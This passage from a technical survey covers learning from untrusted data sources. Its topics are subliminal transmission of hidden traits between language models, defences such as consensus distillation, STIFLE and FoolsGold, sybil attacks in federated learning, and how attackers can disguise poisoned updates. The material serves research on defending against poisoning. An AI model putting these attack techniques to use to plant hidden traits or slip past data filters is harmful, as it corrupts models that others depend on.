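Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000 and q = 1, the share is 3 percent without clean examples and 76 percent with 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), the share stays at 3 percent. The model doesn't explain every result, because in some of the paper's experiments enough poisoned examples transmitted the trait without any clean data.

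It isn't clear how often subliminal learning would matter in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. The effect disappeared when they trained all parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 percent when there were no opening instructions. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent.

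Full fine-tuning offers only partial protection, though. When Clarke and colleagues trained all parameters, the German trait still appeared, but in most runs it faded as training continued.

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an exception. Ordinary preference data consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better, and a selected subset of these pairs can pass a trait to different student models.

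### Comparing what each source teaches

*Defense via Consensus* approaches the problem by comparing the behaviour that datasets produce instead of the datasets themselves. Its method, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, rests on the two assumptions mentioned earlier: the learner knows which source each example came from, and more sources support the wanted behaviour than any single unwanted one. A source supports a behaviour if training on its data makes that behaviour more frequent than in the base model. Every source could therefore be corrupted, as long as enough of them still teach the task and their faults differ. The procedure has three steps:

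1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each source. These copies are the teachers.
2. Let the teachers jointly write a new response to each prompt in the sources, one token at a time, using a rule that favours what they agree on.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new responses.

Five hospitals would need five teachers instead of ten comparisons, and the student never trains on the original responses.

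Averaging the teachers' predictions would not be enough. If one of two teachers doubles a token's probability and the other leaves it unchanged, the average is still 50 percent higher than before. The researchers therefore use two stricter rules. The minimum rule takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The base-relative rule compares each teacher with the base model. If all teachers raise a token's probability, or all lower it, the rule keeps the smallest change. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. It then rescales the results in the same way.

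In an example from the paper, two teachers disagree about all three possible tokens:

| | Token a | Token b | Token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Minimum rule | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Base-relative rule | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Teacher 1 strongly promotes token b. The minimum rule leaves b tied for first place, while the base-relative rule removes the promotion completely.

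The researchers tested the method in three settings. In two of them, both sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also had a fault of its own, either a visible word at the start of every answer or a hidden love of pandas or eagles. In the third, four teachers learned to recognise what a user's request was about, and up to three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. The students did as follows, with three harmful teachers in the last row:

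| Fault | Wanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Visible word | 94.1% ended with a joke | 0 of 320 answers |
| Hidden animal preference | 86.2% ended with a joke | 0.55 percentage points above the base model |
| Harmful medical advice | 86.7% of requests recognised | 2.5% of medical answers |

In the medical test, a model trained on the pooled data recognised 86.1 percent of the requests, compared with 65.8 percent for the base model, but gave harmful advice in 42.5 percent of its medical answers. Because a single harmless teacher was enough to block a change that the other three shared, the consensus method worked with a corrupted majority, which the majority filter can't handle. However, the three harmful teachers had all trained on the same data with different random seeds, so the test doesn't show how the method would do with independently collected sources.

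The student doesn't always match the teachers' joint answers. In another experiment, with five harmful teachers and one harmless one, 5 of the teachers' 320 joint answers under the base-relative rule were harmful and 251 ended with a joke. The student gave 12 harmful answers and 203 that ended with a joke. Pooling gave 28 harmful answers and 280 that ended with a joke.

Requiring unanimity also lets one source block good behaviour. When one of four sources lacked the jokes, the minimum rule produced none in 128 answers. A looser rule, which uses the third-highest of the four probabilities, produced jokes in 104 answers, and the student trained with it did so in 115. But in the medical test with three harmful teachers, the same looser rule gave harmful advice in 36 of 80 answers. The learner therefore has to judge how many sources support the good behaviour and how many might share a fault,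 but can't observe either number.

Differences in wording cause a similar problem. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke" and the other with "Humor", the minimum rule kept only 5 in 128 answers. Comparing short continuations by meaning before applying the rule raised this to 111 in 128.

Comparing learned behaviour can therefore catch hidden preferences that comparing data misses. It should also help against a trigger that only one source teaches, because the other teachers would not support the triggered response. But none of the tests included a hidden trigger, and the paper does not prove a limit on the harm comparable to the filter's error bound. The findings of Clarke and colleagues also raise the possibility that a teacher trained only on a poisoned source behaves normally, leaving the rule no visible fault to block, while the teacher's new responses still carry traces of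 the poison into the mixture. Neither paper tests this case.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that the consensus method doesn't prevent subliminal learning on any individual dataset. That is true of each teacher's dataset, and the method doesn't help a learner with only one source. Their method, STIFLE, uses several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same suspect model. It fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each dataset and looks for the change in parameters that varies least between the copies. Since the tasks differ, this shared change may encode the hidden trait. The learner can then amplify the change to identify the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

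STIFLE thus treats as suspicious the same kind of agreement that the consensus method relies on, because datasets by one author share the author's traits as well as the task. Independent sources share mainly the task. If the same model had written the data for every source, however, the consensus method could preserve that model's trait along with the task.

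## What if the corrupted sources agree with each other?

Corrupted sources gain little by agreeing with each other while they are a minority, because each must still agree with at least one clean source to enter the trusted set. Once they are the majority, they can enter it by agreeing only with each other.

Suppose that only A and B are clean, and that an intruder has altered C, D and E in the same way. The three altered files lie 0.02 from each other and 0.40 from A and B, which are 0.03 apart. With the threshold of 0.10, the filter gives this result:

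| Hospital | Neighbours | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | no |
| B | A | no |
| C | D, E | yes |
| D | C, E | yes |
| E | C, D | yes |

The learner now trains only on corrupted files. FLEA's ranking leads to the same choice. If the three files had been altered in different ways, the trusted set would have been empty, which would at least have been a warning, but when they agree, the result looks normal.

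Filtering can then do more harm than pooling. Suppose a quarter of patients are diabetic and the three corrupted hospitals mislabel 60 percent of them. A model that is always right disagrees with none of the labels in the clean files and 15 percent of those in the altered files, so the two groups are at least 0.15 apart and the filter again keeps C, D and E. Most of the diabetics in the remaining data are mislabeled, and the learner adopts the wrong label. In the pooled data, only 36 percent of diabetics are mislabeled, and ordinary training would probably get the label right.

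### Why no method can succeed in general

A cleverer rule can't solve this problem. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why when exactly half of the data are real. The fake data may have the same distribution as the real data except for a large shift, in which case the learner can't tell from the data which half is real.

The argument carries over to the hospitals. Let A and B label every patient one way, and let C and D label every patient the opposite way. E supplies the same worthless file whatever the truth is. Two explanations fit:

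| | A and B | C and D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | clean | corrupted | corrupted |
| Second explanation | corrupted | clean | corrupted |

Swapping which camp is honest and which is corrupted leaves all five files unchanged, so the learner returns the same model in both cases. For each patient, the model's answer is right under one explanation and wrong under the other. Its risks under the two explanations therefore add up to 100 percent, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more. This would be true even with a million records per hospital. In the theorem against merging, the damage was limited to a kind of patient whose frequency depended on α, but here the two camps can disagree about every patient.

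When five sources split into camps of three and two, the majority filter picks the larger camp. This is right if the corrupted fraction α is 0.4 and wrong if it is 0.6. The files are the same in both cases, so the data can't confirm the learner's assumption that most sources are trustworthy.

Iofinova and colleagues therefore call the problem impossible "in general" when half or more of the sources are harmful. Special cases can still be solved, because the swap works only if the corrupted sources are as numerous and as consistent with each other as the clean ones. If C, D and E all had different faults, A and B would still be the largest group in agreement. The consensus defence relies on a condition of this kind.

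### One actor posing as many sources

Majority agreement is informative only to the extent that the sources are independent. If anyone can register as a source, an attacker can register fictitious hospitals instead of breaking into real ones. Suppose five honest hospitals take part. If an attacker adds five fictitious ones with matching forged files, the required number of neighbours rises to five. Every source has only four, so the filter keeps nothing. With six fictitious hospitals, the filter keeps all six and drops the five honest ones.

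Security researchers call such false identities sybils. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, show how few an attacker may need when a server simply averages updates. Ten honest participants trained a classifier of handwritten digits, and each held the images of one digit. The sybils held images of the digit 1 with the label 7:

| Sybils | 1s classified as 7 | Accuracy on the other digits |
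|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 88.8% |

Two of the twelve participants were sybils, but only one honest participant had any 1s, so the sybils outnumbered honest participants two to one on the question that mattered to the attacker.

Sources can also depend on each other without any attacker. Suppose each hospital's records have a 10 percent chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least three of five hospitals are faulty is about 0.9 percent. But if hospitals C, D and E use the same export software, and that software has a 10 percent chance of garbling the labels, the chance of a faulty majority is 10 percent, because the filter counts one software error as three votes.

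Copied records weaken the guarantee even when they are correct. The term s(km) in the error bound relies on the k clean sources holding km independent examples. If three clean hospitals all pass on the same 1,000 records, the merged file has 3,000 rows but no more information than one hospital's file. If the estimation error is 1/√n for n independent records, it is 0.032 rather than the 0.018 that 3,000 independent records would give.

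A learner who knows where the data came from can count origins instead of files. If C, D and E share one origin, there are three independent sources (A, B and the shared origin), and each needs one neighbour. A and B are neighbours, and the shared origin has none, so the filter keeps the two clean hospitals. If the learner doesn't know the origins, a distance of exactly zero between files suggests copying, because independent clean files differ by chance. However, an attacker can avoid this by inventing new patients for each file and labelling them with the same false rule, so that the forged files also differ by chance.

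### Similarity as a warning sign

Fung and colleagues turn the majority filter's logic around. Their method, FoolsGold, reduces the influence of participants whose updates are unusually alike. They reason that sybils push the model towards one shared goal, while honest participants with different data push it in different directions. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Add up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
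2. Compute the cosine similarity between every two totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
3. Give each participant a weight of 1 minus its highest similarity to anyone else, with an allowance for participants that happen to resemble a more suspicious one.
4. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 1, then push them towards 0 or 1.
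5. Multiply each new update by its sender's weight.

Suppose the sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and no honest participant has a similarity above 0.10. The sybils get a weight of 0.05 and the honest participants 0.90, which become 0.056 and 1 after rescaling. The final push then sets the sybils' weight to 0. Without it, an attacker could make up for the small weight with numbers, since 990 sybils with a weight of 0.056 would count as much as 55 honest participants. FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 sybils against ten honest participants, but the same attack succeeded when Fung and colleagues left out the push.

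FoolsGold doesn't need a limit on the number of attackers, but it does need at least one honest participant with data on every class. MultiKrum did worse in the same tests, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of sybils. It failed once sybils made up more than a third of the participants. MultiKrum removed honest participants because their updates varied widely, while the sybils' updates hardly varied at all.

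FoolsGold fails against a lone attacker because there is no accomplice for the attacker to resemble. Fung and colleagues found that MultiKrum, set to expect one attacker, could handle this case without interfering with FoolsGold. In a test on network traffic records, FoolsGold also penalised an honest participant for resembling the attacker.

Attackers who know the method can disguise their similarity. Two sybils can add a random vector to one update and subtract it from the other, so the updates look different but their sum is unchanged. Comparing only the parameters that matter most for predictions defeated this trick, since noise in those parameters would also weaken the attack. An attacker can also hold back harmful updates whenever its sybils' measured similarity is high. With a very strict limit on similarity, this took at least ten sybils for every honest participant who held the targeted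 data, which is expensive if identities cost money but easy if they are free. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) builds on the same idea in SybilWall, a defence for training without a central server.

The choice between the two assumptions depends on how much honest sources should resemble each other. The majority filter suits a group of known, independent hospitals that sample the same population. Their files should be alike, and someone would have to compromise several institutions to form a false majority. FoolsGold suits an open system in which new identities are easy to create and honest users have different data. Fung and colleagues also report success when all honest participants had the same data distribution, which they attribute to random variation in updates computed on small batches. Whole datasets vary much less, so a rule that penalized similarity would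 penalize the hospitals with large, clean files.

### Weighting sources by a reference set

A small amount of trusted data can break the tie between two camps. The 2019 method of Konstantinov and Lampert measures each source's discrepancy to a reference set, so N sources need only N comparisons and no majority has to be clean. Instead of keeping or dropping a source, the method gives source i a weight wᵢ. The weights are at least zero, add up to 1 and minimise

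Σ wᵢ · dᵢ + λ · √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the discrepancy between source i and the reference set, and mᵢ is the number of examples in source i. The learner then chooses the model with the lowest weighted empirical risk.

The objective comes from a bound on the model's excess risk. The first sum accounts for the error from using data that differ from the reference set. The second accounts for the error from using too few examples. If the weights are spread evenly over n examples in total, the square root equals 1/√n. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two, and the learner picks it by cross-validation on the reference set, training on part of the set and testing on the rest.

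Solving the minimisation shows that each weight is proportional to the source's size times the amount by which its discrepancy falls below a cut-off. Sources above the cut-off get nothing, and a larger λ raises the cut-off. Take the five hospitals with the corrupted majority, and add a reference set of 100 records as a sixth source with a discrepancy of 0. Let A and B lie 0.10 from it, because such a small set is imprecise, and let C, D and E lie 0.40 from it. The weights in percent are then:

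| λ | Reference set | A and B, each | C, D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 0 |
| 14 | 6.3 | 46.9 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 24.6 | 16.0 |
| Very large | 2.0 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

At one extreme of λ, the learner uses only its own records, and at the other it pools all the records. With any λ between 1 and 14, it uses both clean hospitals and none of the corrupted ones, even though most of the hospitals are corrupted.

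Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, where the model had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. For each product, the model had 100 reference reviews and 100 reviews of every other product. Nobody had corrupted the other products' reviews, but many were about very different products. The method's average error was 28.9 percent, compared with 30.1 percent for training on the reference set alone and 31.2 percent for pooling all the reviews.

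A second experiment used deliberate corruption. The researchers split 30,000 animal images into a reference set and 59 sources of 500 images each, and corrupted up to all 59 sources. The six types of corruption included shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colour channels. With 85 attributes to predict, such as whether the animal is black, there were 510 comparisons at each level of corruption. The table gives the number in which the weighting method clearly beat each alternative:

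| Corrupted sources | 10 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set alone | 505 | 487 | 442 | 325 | 0 |
| Pooling | 115 | 370 | 468 | 479 | 484 |
| Median of separate models' predictions | 47 | 336 | 504 | 502 | 499 |

The other comparisons in the table showed no clear difference. The median works well while most sources are clean and fails once more than half are corrupted, as expected from the symmetry argument. The weighting method still drew useful information from nine clean sources when 50 were corrupted. With no clean sources left, it matched training on the reference set alone, which is the best that could be expected.

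None of these corruptions was designed to defeat the method. Konstantinov and colleagues also note that the theory behind it covers only an adversary who can choose the distribution a source samples from, not one who can choose the individual records. Tampering with the trusted records alone is enough to decide which group of sources the method favors. If privacy rules force each source to compute its own discrepancy, a dishonest source could report a false value, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the computation on hardware that can prove it ran correctly.

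### Several answers instead of one

Even without trusted data, a learner can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. This is called list-decodable learning, and Charikar and colleagues take it up from earlier work on clustering. They also introduce semi-verified learning, in which the learner has a few verified examples as well, and ask how few are enough.

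Write c for the clean share, 1 − α. A group of sources can be the clean one only if it makes up at least a share c of the total, and at most 1/c such groups fit side by side without overlapping. With c = 0.4 there is room for two. The learner could train one model on A and B and another on C, D and E, and hand over both. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of order 1/c contains an estimate whose error is at most of order

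σ√(log(2/c)/c),

where σ is the largest standard deviation of the clean data in any direction. The number of measurements doesn't appear in the bound. Their general result is less useful for other tasks, and they concede that for linear classification it is "essentially vacuous", because a model that ignores the data already meets it.

A learner can use verified examples to pick the right answer from the list. The chance that a bad candidate outperforms a good one on verified examples shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so choosing among M candidates takes only about log M of them. The hospitals' two models disagree about certain patients, and a doctor could settle which model is right by re-examining a few of those patients. Conversely, if v verified examples are enough to learn from, a learner with none can build a list by repeatedly drawing v untrusted examples at random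 and treating them as verified. Each draw is entirely clean with probability about cᵛ, so a list built from about (1/c)ᵛ draws probably contains a good answer. With c = 0.4 and v = 3, that is about 16 draws.

Making a list is easy when the sources are large. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, point out that a single clean source is enough once it holds about as many examples as there are coefficients to estimate, so the hospitals could simply train five models. Film ratings are harder because each user rates only a few films and most users may be unreliable. An earlier algorithm needed about 1/c examples per source and returned about 1/c² candidates. Provided that the inputs are sufficiently well behaved, Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm returns only about 1/c candidates and can work with smaller sources in exchange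 for more computing time. If one user in a hundred is reliable, that means about 100 candidates instead of 10,000, leaving out constants. The algorithm improves its candidates in rounds, each of which would multiply their number, so it keeps only those that fit about a fraction c of the sources better than any distant candidate does.

Short lists have limited accuracy. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, no list whose length is a fixed power of 1/c can guarantee an error below the order of √log(1/c). Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that longer lists remove this limit. To reach an error of ε, the learner needs

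exp(O(log²(1/c)/ε²))

candidates, and no method can do with substantially fewer. The O stands for an unknown constant factor. Halving ε quadruples the exponent, so a list of 10 would grow to 10,000. Choosing from even such a long list takes few verified examples, because their number depends on the logarithm of its length. It is of order log²(1/c)/ε⁴, however many measurements each record has. Verified data alone would require about d/ε² examples for d measurements, so the untrusted data help most when d is large.

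A trusted expert can also help when labels are crowdsourced. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) considers workers who label examples for a simple threshold rule. Most of the workers may be hostile, and the rest make occasional mistakes. With limited access to an expert who is always right, the learner can still find the rule using a manageable number of labels. It needs fewer labels if workers also compare pairs of examples, which is easier than labelling them.

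### When some sources are known to be safer

The majority filter gives every source one vote, but a learner may know that some sources are more reliable than others. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) study a version of this problem in which each example has its own known probability of corruption. If all these probabilities are at least one half, learning is again impossible in general. Otherwise, the examples with low probabilities can take the place of a clean majority.

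For estimating the average of data that lie within a distance r of the origin, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the best possible expected squared error is of order

r² · min over t of (1/n(t) + t²),

where n(t) is the number of examples whose corruption rate is at most t. The learner can reach this by choosing the best t and discarding everything above it. Suppose one hospital has 1,000 records with a rate of 2 percent and another has 10,000 with a rate of 20 percent. Using only the smaller hospital gives 0.001 + 0.0004 = 0.0014 inside the brackets, while using both gives about 0.040. If the larger hospital's rate were 3 percent, using both would give 0.0010, and its records would be worth including. The learner doesn't need exact rates, since upper limits that are correct to within a constant factor are enough.

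Semi-verified learning is the extreme case, where a few examples have a corruption rate of zero and the rest have a rate close to 1. The simple cut-off would discard all the untrusted data, and its error for normally distributed data would grow with the number of measurements. Charikar and colleagues' method avoids that growth, so discarding the less reliable examples isn't always best. For normally distributed data with many measurements, Chaudhuri and colleagues' upper and lower limits on the squared error differ by a factor of √d. They leave open how best to combine examples of unequal reliability.

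## What if the honest sources differ from one another?

Suppose hospitals A, B and C treat adults, D and E treat children, and all five provide accurate records. Each record holds a resting heart rate and an age. Children's hearts beat faster, so 120 beats a minute is normal for a one-year-old but not for an adult. The rule "follow-up above 100" is wrong for 5 percent of the adults and 40 percent of the children, so the discrepancy between an adult hospital and a children's hospital is at least 0.35. Suppose it is exactly 0.35, and the discrepancy between hospitals of the same kind is at most 0.05. With a threshold of 0.10, D and E have only each other as neighbours, and the filter drops both.

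A linear classifier could work for all the patients by lowering its cut-off as age rises, but it would need the children's records to learn this. The filter drops those records even though one model fits everyone, because discrepancy is measured over every model in the class, including the rule that ignores age. A richer class wouldn't reduce the discrepancy between the files.

The distances follow the same pattern as when an intruder altered D and E in the same way. A pairwise distance measures how much two files differ, but it doesn't show why they differ. Which hospitals count as unusual also depends on which ones take part. If B and C left, the filter would keep the two children's hospitals and drop A.

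Raising the threshold to 0.35 would keep all five hospitals, but it would also let manipulators distort their data more. A model's error measured on a kept file could then differ from its error at the nearest clean hospital by up to 0.40 instead of 0.15. Rules for combining model updates have the same weakness, because their error limits grow with the spread of the honest updates.

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that training schemes often undervalue or exclude participants with rare data, even though such data may be critical to how well the model generalises. Schemes that reward participants for their contributions can even punish those who are "honest but nonconforming".

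Rare records can also get lost when every source holds some. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, added noise to ten participants' updates for privacy, then combined the updates by taking medians. With the most noise, the model caught 52.5 percent of one rare type of network attack and 20 percent of the rarest, which had five examples. They suspect that noise makes rare signals look like manipulation, which the median then suppresses. However, the noise seems to be the main cause, and detection of both types recovered when they reduced it.

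### Sources that differ slightly

Iofinova and colleagues extend FLEA's guarantee to clean sources that differ a little. The learner wants a model for a target distribution p, and each clean source i has its own distribution pᵢ. The two differ by at most η in total variation. The same limit applies within each of the two groups that the model should treat alike. If most sources are clean and all are large enough, the filtered data misstate every model's risk and fairness by at most

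O(η) + Õ(1/√m),

where Õ hides logarithms as well as constants.

A shift of η in total variation changes a model's error by at most η, so each clean source estimates the target risk to within s(m) + η instead of s(m). By the earlier proof, a kept source is then off by at most 3s(m) + 3η. FLEA doesn't need to know η because it ranks the sources. A fixed threshold would have to rise to 2s(m) + 2η, so the learner would have to guess how much honest sources differ.

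The theorem also requires 18η to be smaller than the smaller group's share of the population. If that group makes up 4 percent of patients, η must be below 0.0022, and even with two equal groups it must be below 0.028. FLEA did well on the 51 census regions, but real regions may easily differ by more than these limits allow. The children's hospitals are far outside them. If 60 percent of the target population are adults, a hospital for adults has a total variation distance of 0.4 from that population, and a children's hospital has a distance of 0.6.

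Iofinova and colleagues add that the sources FLEA keeps differ from each other no more than the clean sources do. This is true in the example, where FLEA keeps A, B and C, but the children's data is still lost.

They believe that some error of order η is unavoidable and illustrate this with a threshold classifier. Suppose a measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the target population, patients who measure 0.5 or more need follow-up, but a source labels them as if the cut-off were 0.5 + η. The source mislabels only the patients between the two cut-offs, who make up a share η of the population, so the best model for its data has an error of η on the target population. If η is 0.05 and every clean source has this fault, the learner misjudges one patient in twenty even without corruption. If sources erred in opposite directions, their errors could partly cancel out, so the example shows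 the worst case rather than the usual one.

### One shared model or many

In the threshold example, the sources disagree about the right label. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) studies sources that agree on the label but see different inputs, as the adult and children's hospitals do. Qiao proves that a single corrupted source can then make it impossible to learn one model that works for every honest source, however much data there is. This holds for any hypothesis class with a VC dimension of at least 2.

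His proof applies to the five hospitals. Suppose all the patients at D and E are children of one kind. D's records all have the label "follow-up" and E's all have the label "no follow-up", so one of the two hospitals must be corrupted. The records would be the same whichever one it is. A shared model has to give all these children the same label, and if that label is wrong, it is wrong for every patient at an honest hospital. Four of the five hospitals are honest, but the three for adults have no records of children, so their data can't show whether D or E is corrupted.

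Training a separate model for each hospital avoids the problem. D gets a model that recommends follow-up and E gets one that doesn't, so whichever hospital is honest gets the right model, and the learner doesn't need to find out which one is lying.

The drawback is that training alone gives up the benefit of sharing data. With N sources, it takes about N times as many examples in total as learning for one source. Qiao gives an algorithm that reduces this factor to the order of

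αN + ln N,

provided that N is at most of the order of the VC dimension. For 1,000 sources with 1 percent corrupted, that is about 17 instead of 1,000, leaving out constants. In each round, the algorithm finds a classifier that fits the data of at least nine tenths of the remaining sources. It tests the classifier on new examples from each source and gives it to those where it works, which with high probability are at least half. Once corrupted sources could make up more than a tenth of those left, the algorithm trains a separate model for each.

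The algorithm assumes that honest labels contain no errors and that sources can supply more examples on request. It also takes exponential time because it searches through groups of sources. Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm can achieve comparable savings.

*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives similar protection to users who repeatedly choose which expert's predictions to follow. If all the users are honest and have similar tastes, the algorithm does as well as pooling their data. Adding users never makes the results much worse for the others, even if the overwhelming majority of users are hostile.

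### When averaging beats a majority rule

If the goal is a single model, plain averaging can be more accurate than a robust rule when honest sources differ. Suppose the five hospitals train a model with one parameter by sending updates. B and C, which treat adults, send 0, and the children's hospitals D and E send 1. A has false labels and sends −1. The average of the four honest updates is 0.5. The mean of all five is 0.2, which is off by 0.3, and the median is 0, which is off by 0.5. The median is less accurate here because it is the middle value, which comes from an adult hospital and doesn't reflect the children's hospitals. But if A sent −100 instead, the mean would be −19.6 and the median would still be 0.

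*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument precise for networks without a central server. Each participant trains its own model and repeatedly combines it with those of the participants it is connected to. Corrupted participants train on false labels but otherwise follow the procedure.

They call a combining rule majority-dominant if it returns a model z whenever all the honest inputs equal z and form a strict majority. The rule has no information about which inputs are honest, so it must return z whenever more than half of its inputs equal z, even if the others are honest too. One such rule is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging the rest.

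Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient, and let α_max be the largest corrupted share in any honest participant's neighbourhood, counting the participant itself. Peng and colleagues measure error by the squared length of the remaining gradient, which is zero at an optimum. When honest data differ strongly, the worst-case errors are of the order of

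majority-dominant rules, at best: α_max² · ξ²

weighted averaging: α² · ξ².

Averaging therefore has the advantage when corruption is more concentrated in some neighbourhood than in the network as a whole. It also keeps its guarantee when the honest participants are connected only through corrupted ones, or when they have few connections and many corrupted neighbours. The guarantees for the robust rules can fail in either case.

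Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and a neural network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They used ten participants and corrupted one by reversing the order of its labels, so that the digit 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. In one of the three networks linking participants, the corrupted participant was connected to everyone while the honest ones formed a line. Here α is 1/10 and α_max is 1/3, so the limit for majority-dominant rules is about eleven times as high. When each participant had classes of its own, averaging was the best method in this network and among the best in the other two.

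Averaging's advantage depended on strong differences between participants' data. When all participants had similar data, some robust rules beat averaging in the same network. When the differences were mild, two majority-dominant rules were the most accurate in one of the other networks.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied training with a central server in an earlier paper, *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They prove that averaging reaches the best possible order of error for any corrupted share if honest data differ enough. They give the example of hackers who relabel spam as legitimate email in a secure mail system.

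Both results assume that a corrupted participant's gradient can't move arbitrarily far from the honest average, which rules out the update of −100. In the simple classifier that Peng and colleagues analyse, false labels alone meet this condition because they leave the inputs unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption fails if participants can alter their data or models at will, and a corrupted source in the majority filter's setting can do so. The results are also about updates, not datasets. They are a good reason not to use a majority rule against careless labelling when sources differ greatly, but they don't show that pooling is safe against an intruder.

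### The price of variety

If an adversary can rewrite whole datasets, robust rules are again the right choice. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of smooth losses and any α below one half, training with a trimmed mean reaches the lowest order of error possible for any gradient-based method. This error is proportional to α times the average squared difference between honest gradients.

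Suppose 95 hospitals report an average of 0 for some measurement and five report 10, and at most five hospitals are corrupted. If the five are corrupted, the honest average may be 0. If every hospital is honest, it is 0.5. The reports are the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Neither more records per hospital nor more hospitals in the same proportions would lower that minimum error.

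Farhadkhani and colleagues also compare corruption of whole sources with corruption of a few records in every source. In the second case, the unavoidable error depends on how much records vary within a source, not on how much the sources differ. When sources differ a lot, the same number of bad records therefore does more harm if they fill a few sources completely than if they are spread across all of them.

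Tian and colleagues add the cost of limited data and ask how well each source can do with a model of its own. Let h be the typical difference between a source and the average of all sources, measured by their gradients, and let hᵢ be the largest difference allowed for source i. With N sources of m examples and d parameters, no method can in general estimate the best shared parameters with an error below the order of

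√(d/(Nm)) + √α · h + α/√m.

In the example with 100 hospitals, h is 2.18 if all are honest, and √α · h is 0.49, almost exactly the gap between the two possible averages. The term disappears when α is zero, because Tian and colleagues define the best shared model as the one with the lowest average risk over all the sources. Differences between the sources then don't bias it.

For a personal model at source i, the limit is of the order of

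the smaller of √(d/(Nm)) + √α · h + hᵢ + α/√m and √(d/m).

The second expression is the error of training alone. Leaving out constants in all these figures, that error is 0.10 in an example with 100 hospitals, 1,000 records each, 10 parameters, α = 0.1 and h = 0.03. For an ordinary hospital with hᵢ = 0.02, the first expression is 0.043, well below the error of training alone. For a lone children's hospital with hᵢ = 0.20, it is 0.22, so this hospital should rely on its own data.

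Their algorithm filters the sources' gradients in every round to get a robust shared gradient. Each source then compares its own gradient with the shared one. If the two are within a set distance of each other, the source uses the shared gradient. Otherwise, it uses its own gradient, moved that distance towards the shared one. The algorithm matches the limits up to logarithmic factors when each source has at least about as many examples as there are parameters.

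In a simulation, 40 sources had 50 examples each to estimate 50 coefficients, and eight sources were corrupted. The table gives the average error at the clean sources for several values of their typical distance from a common centre:

| Distance from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| Median of gradients, one shared model | 0.41 | 1.21 | 2.29 | 3.21 |
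| Best filter with one shared model | 0.21 | 1.03 | 2.02 | 2.85 |
| Tian and colleagues' personal models | 0.22 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.62 |

At a distance of 2, even the best shared model is slightly worse than training alone, although its filter handles the corruption well. The personal models still benefit from sharing. However, the corrupted sources were easy to recognise because their coefficients pointed the opposite way and were three times as large.

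Tian and colleagues also used smartphone data from 30 volunteers to predict whether a person was sitting. When a quarter of the volunteers' data was corrupted, the personal models were wrong 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.9 percent for training alone, 5.0 percent for the median and 14.9 percent for pooling. Without corruption, pooling was wrong 3.7 percent of the time and the personal models 2.1 percent, so differences between honest volunteers mattered here too. Neither experiment included the majority filter.

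### Keeping the minority's data

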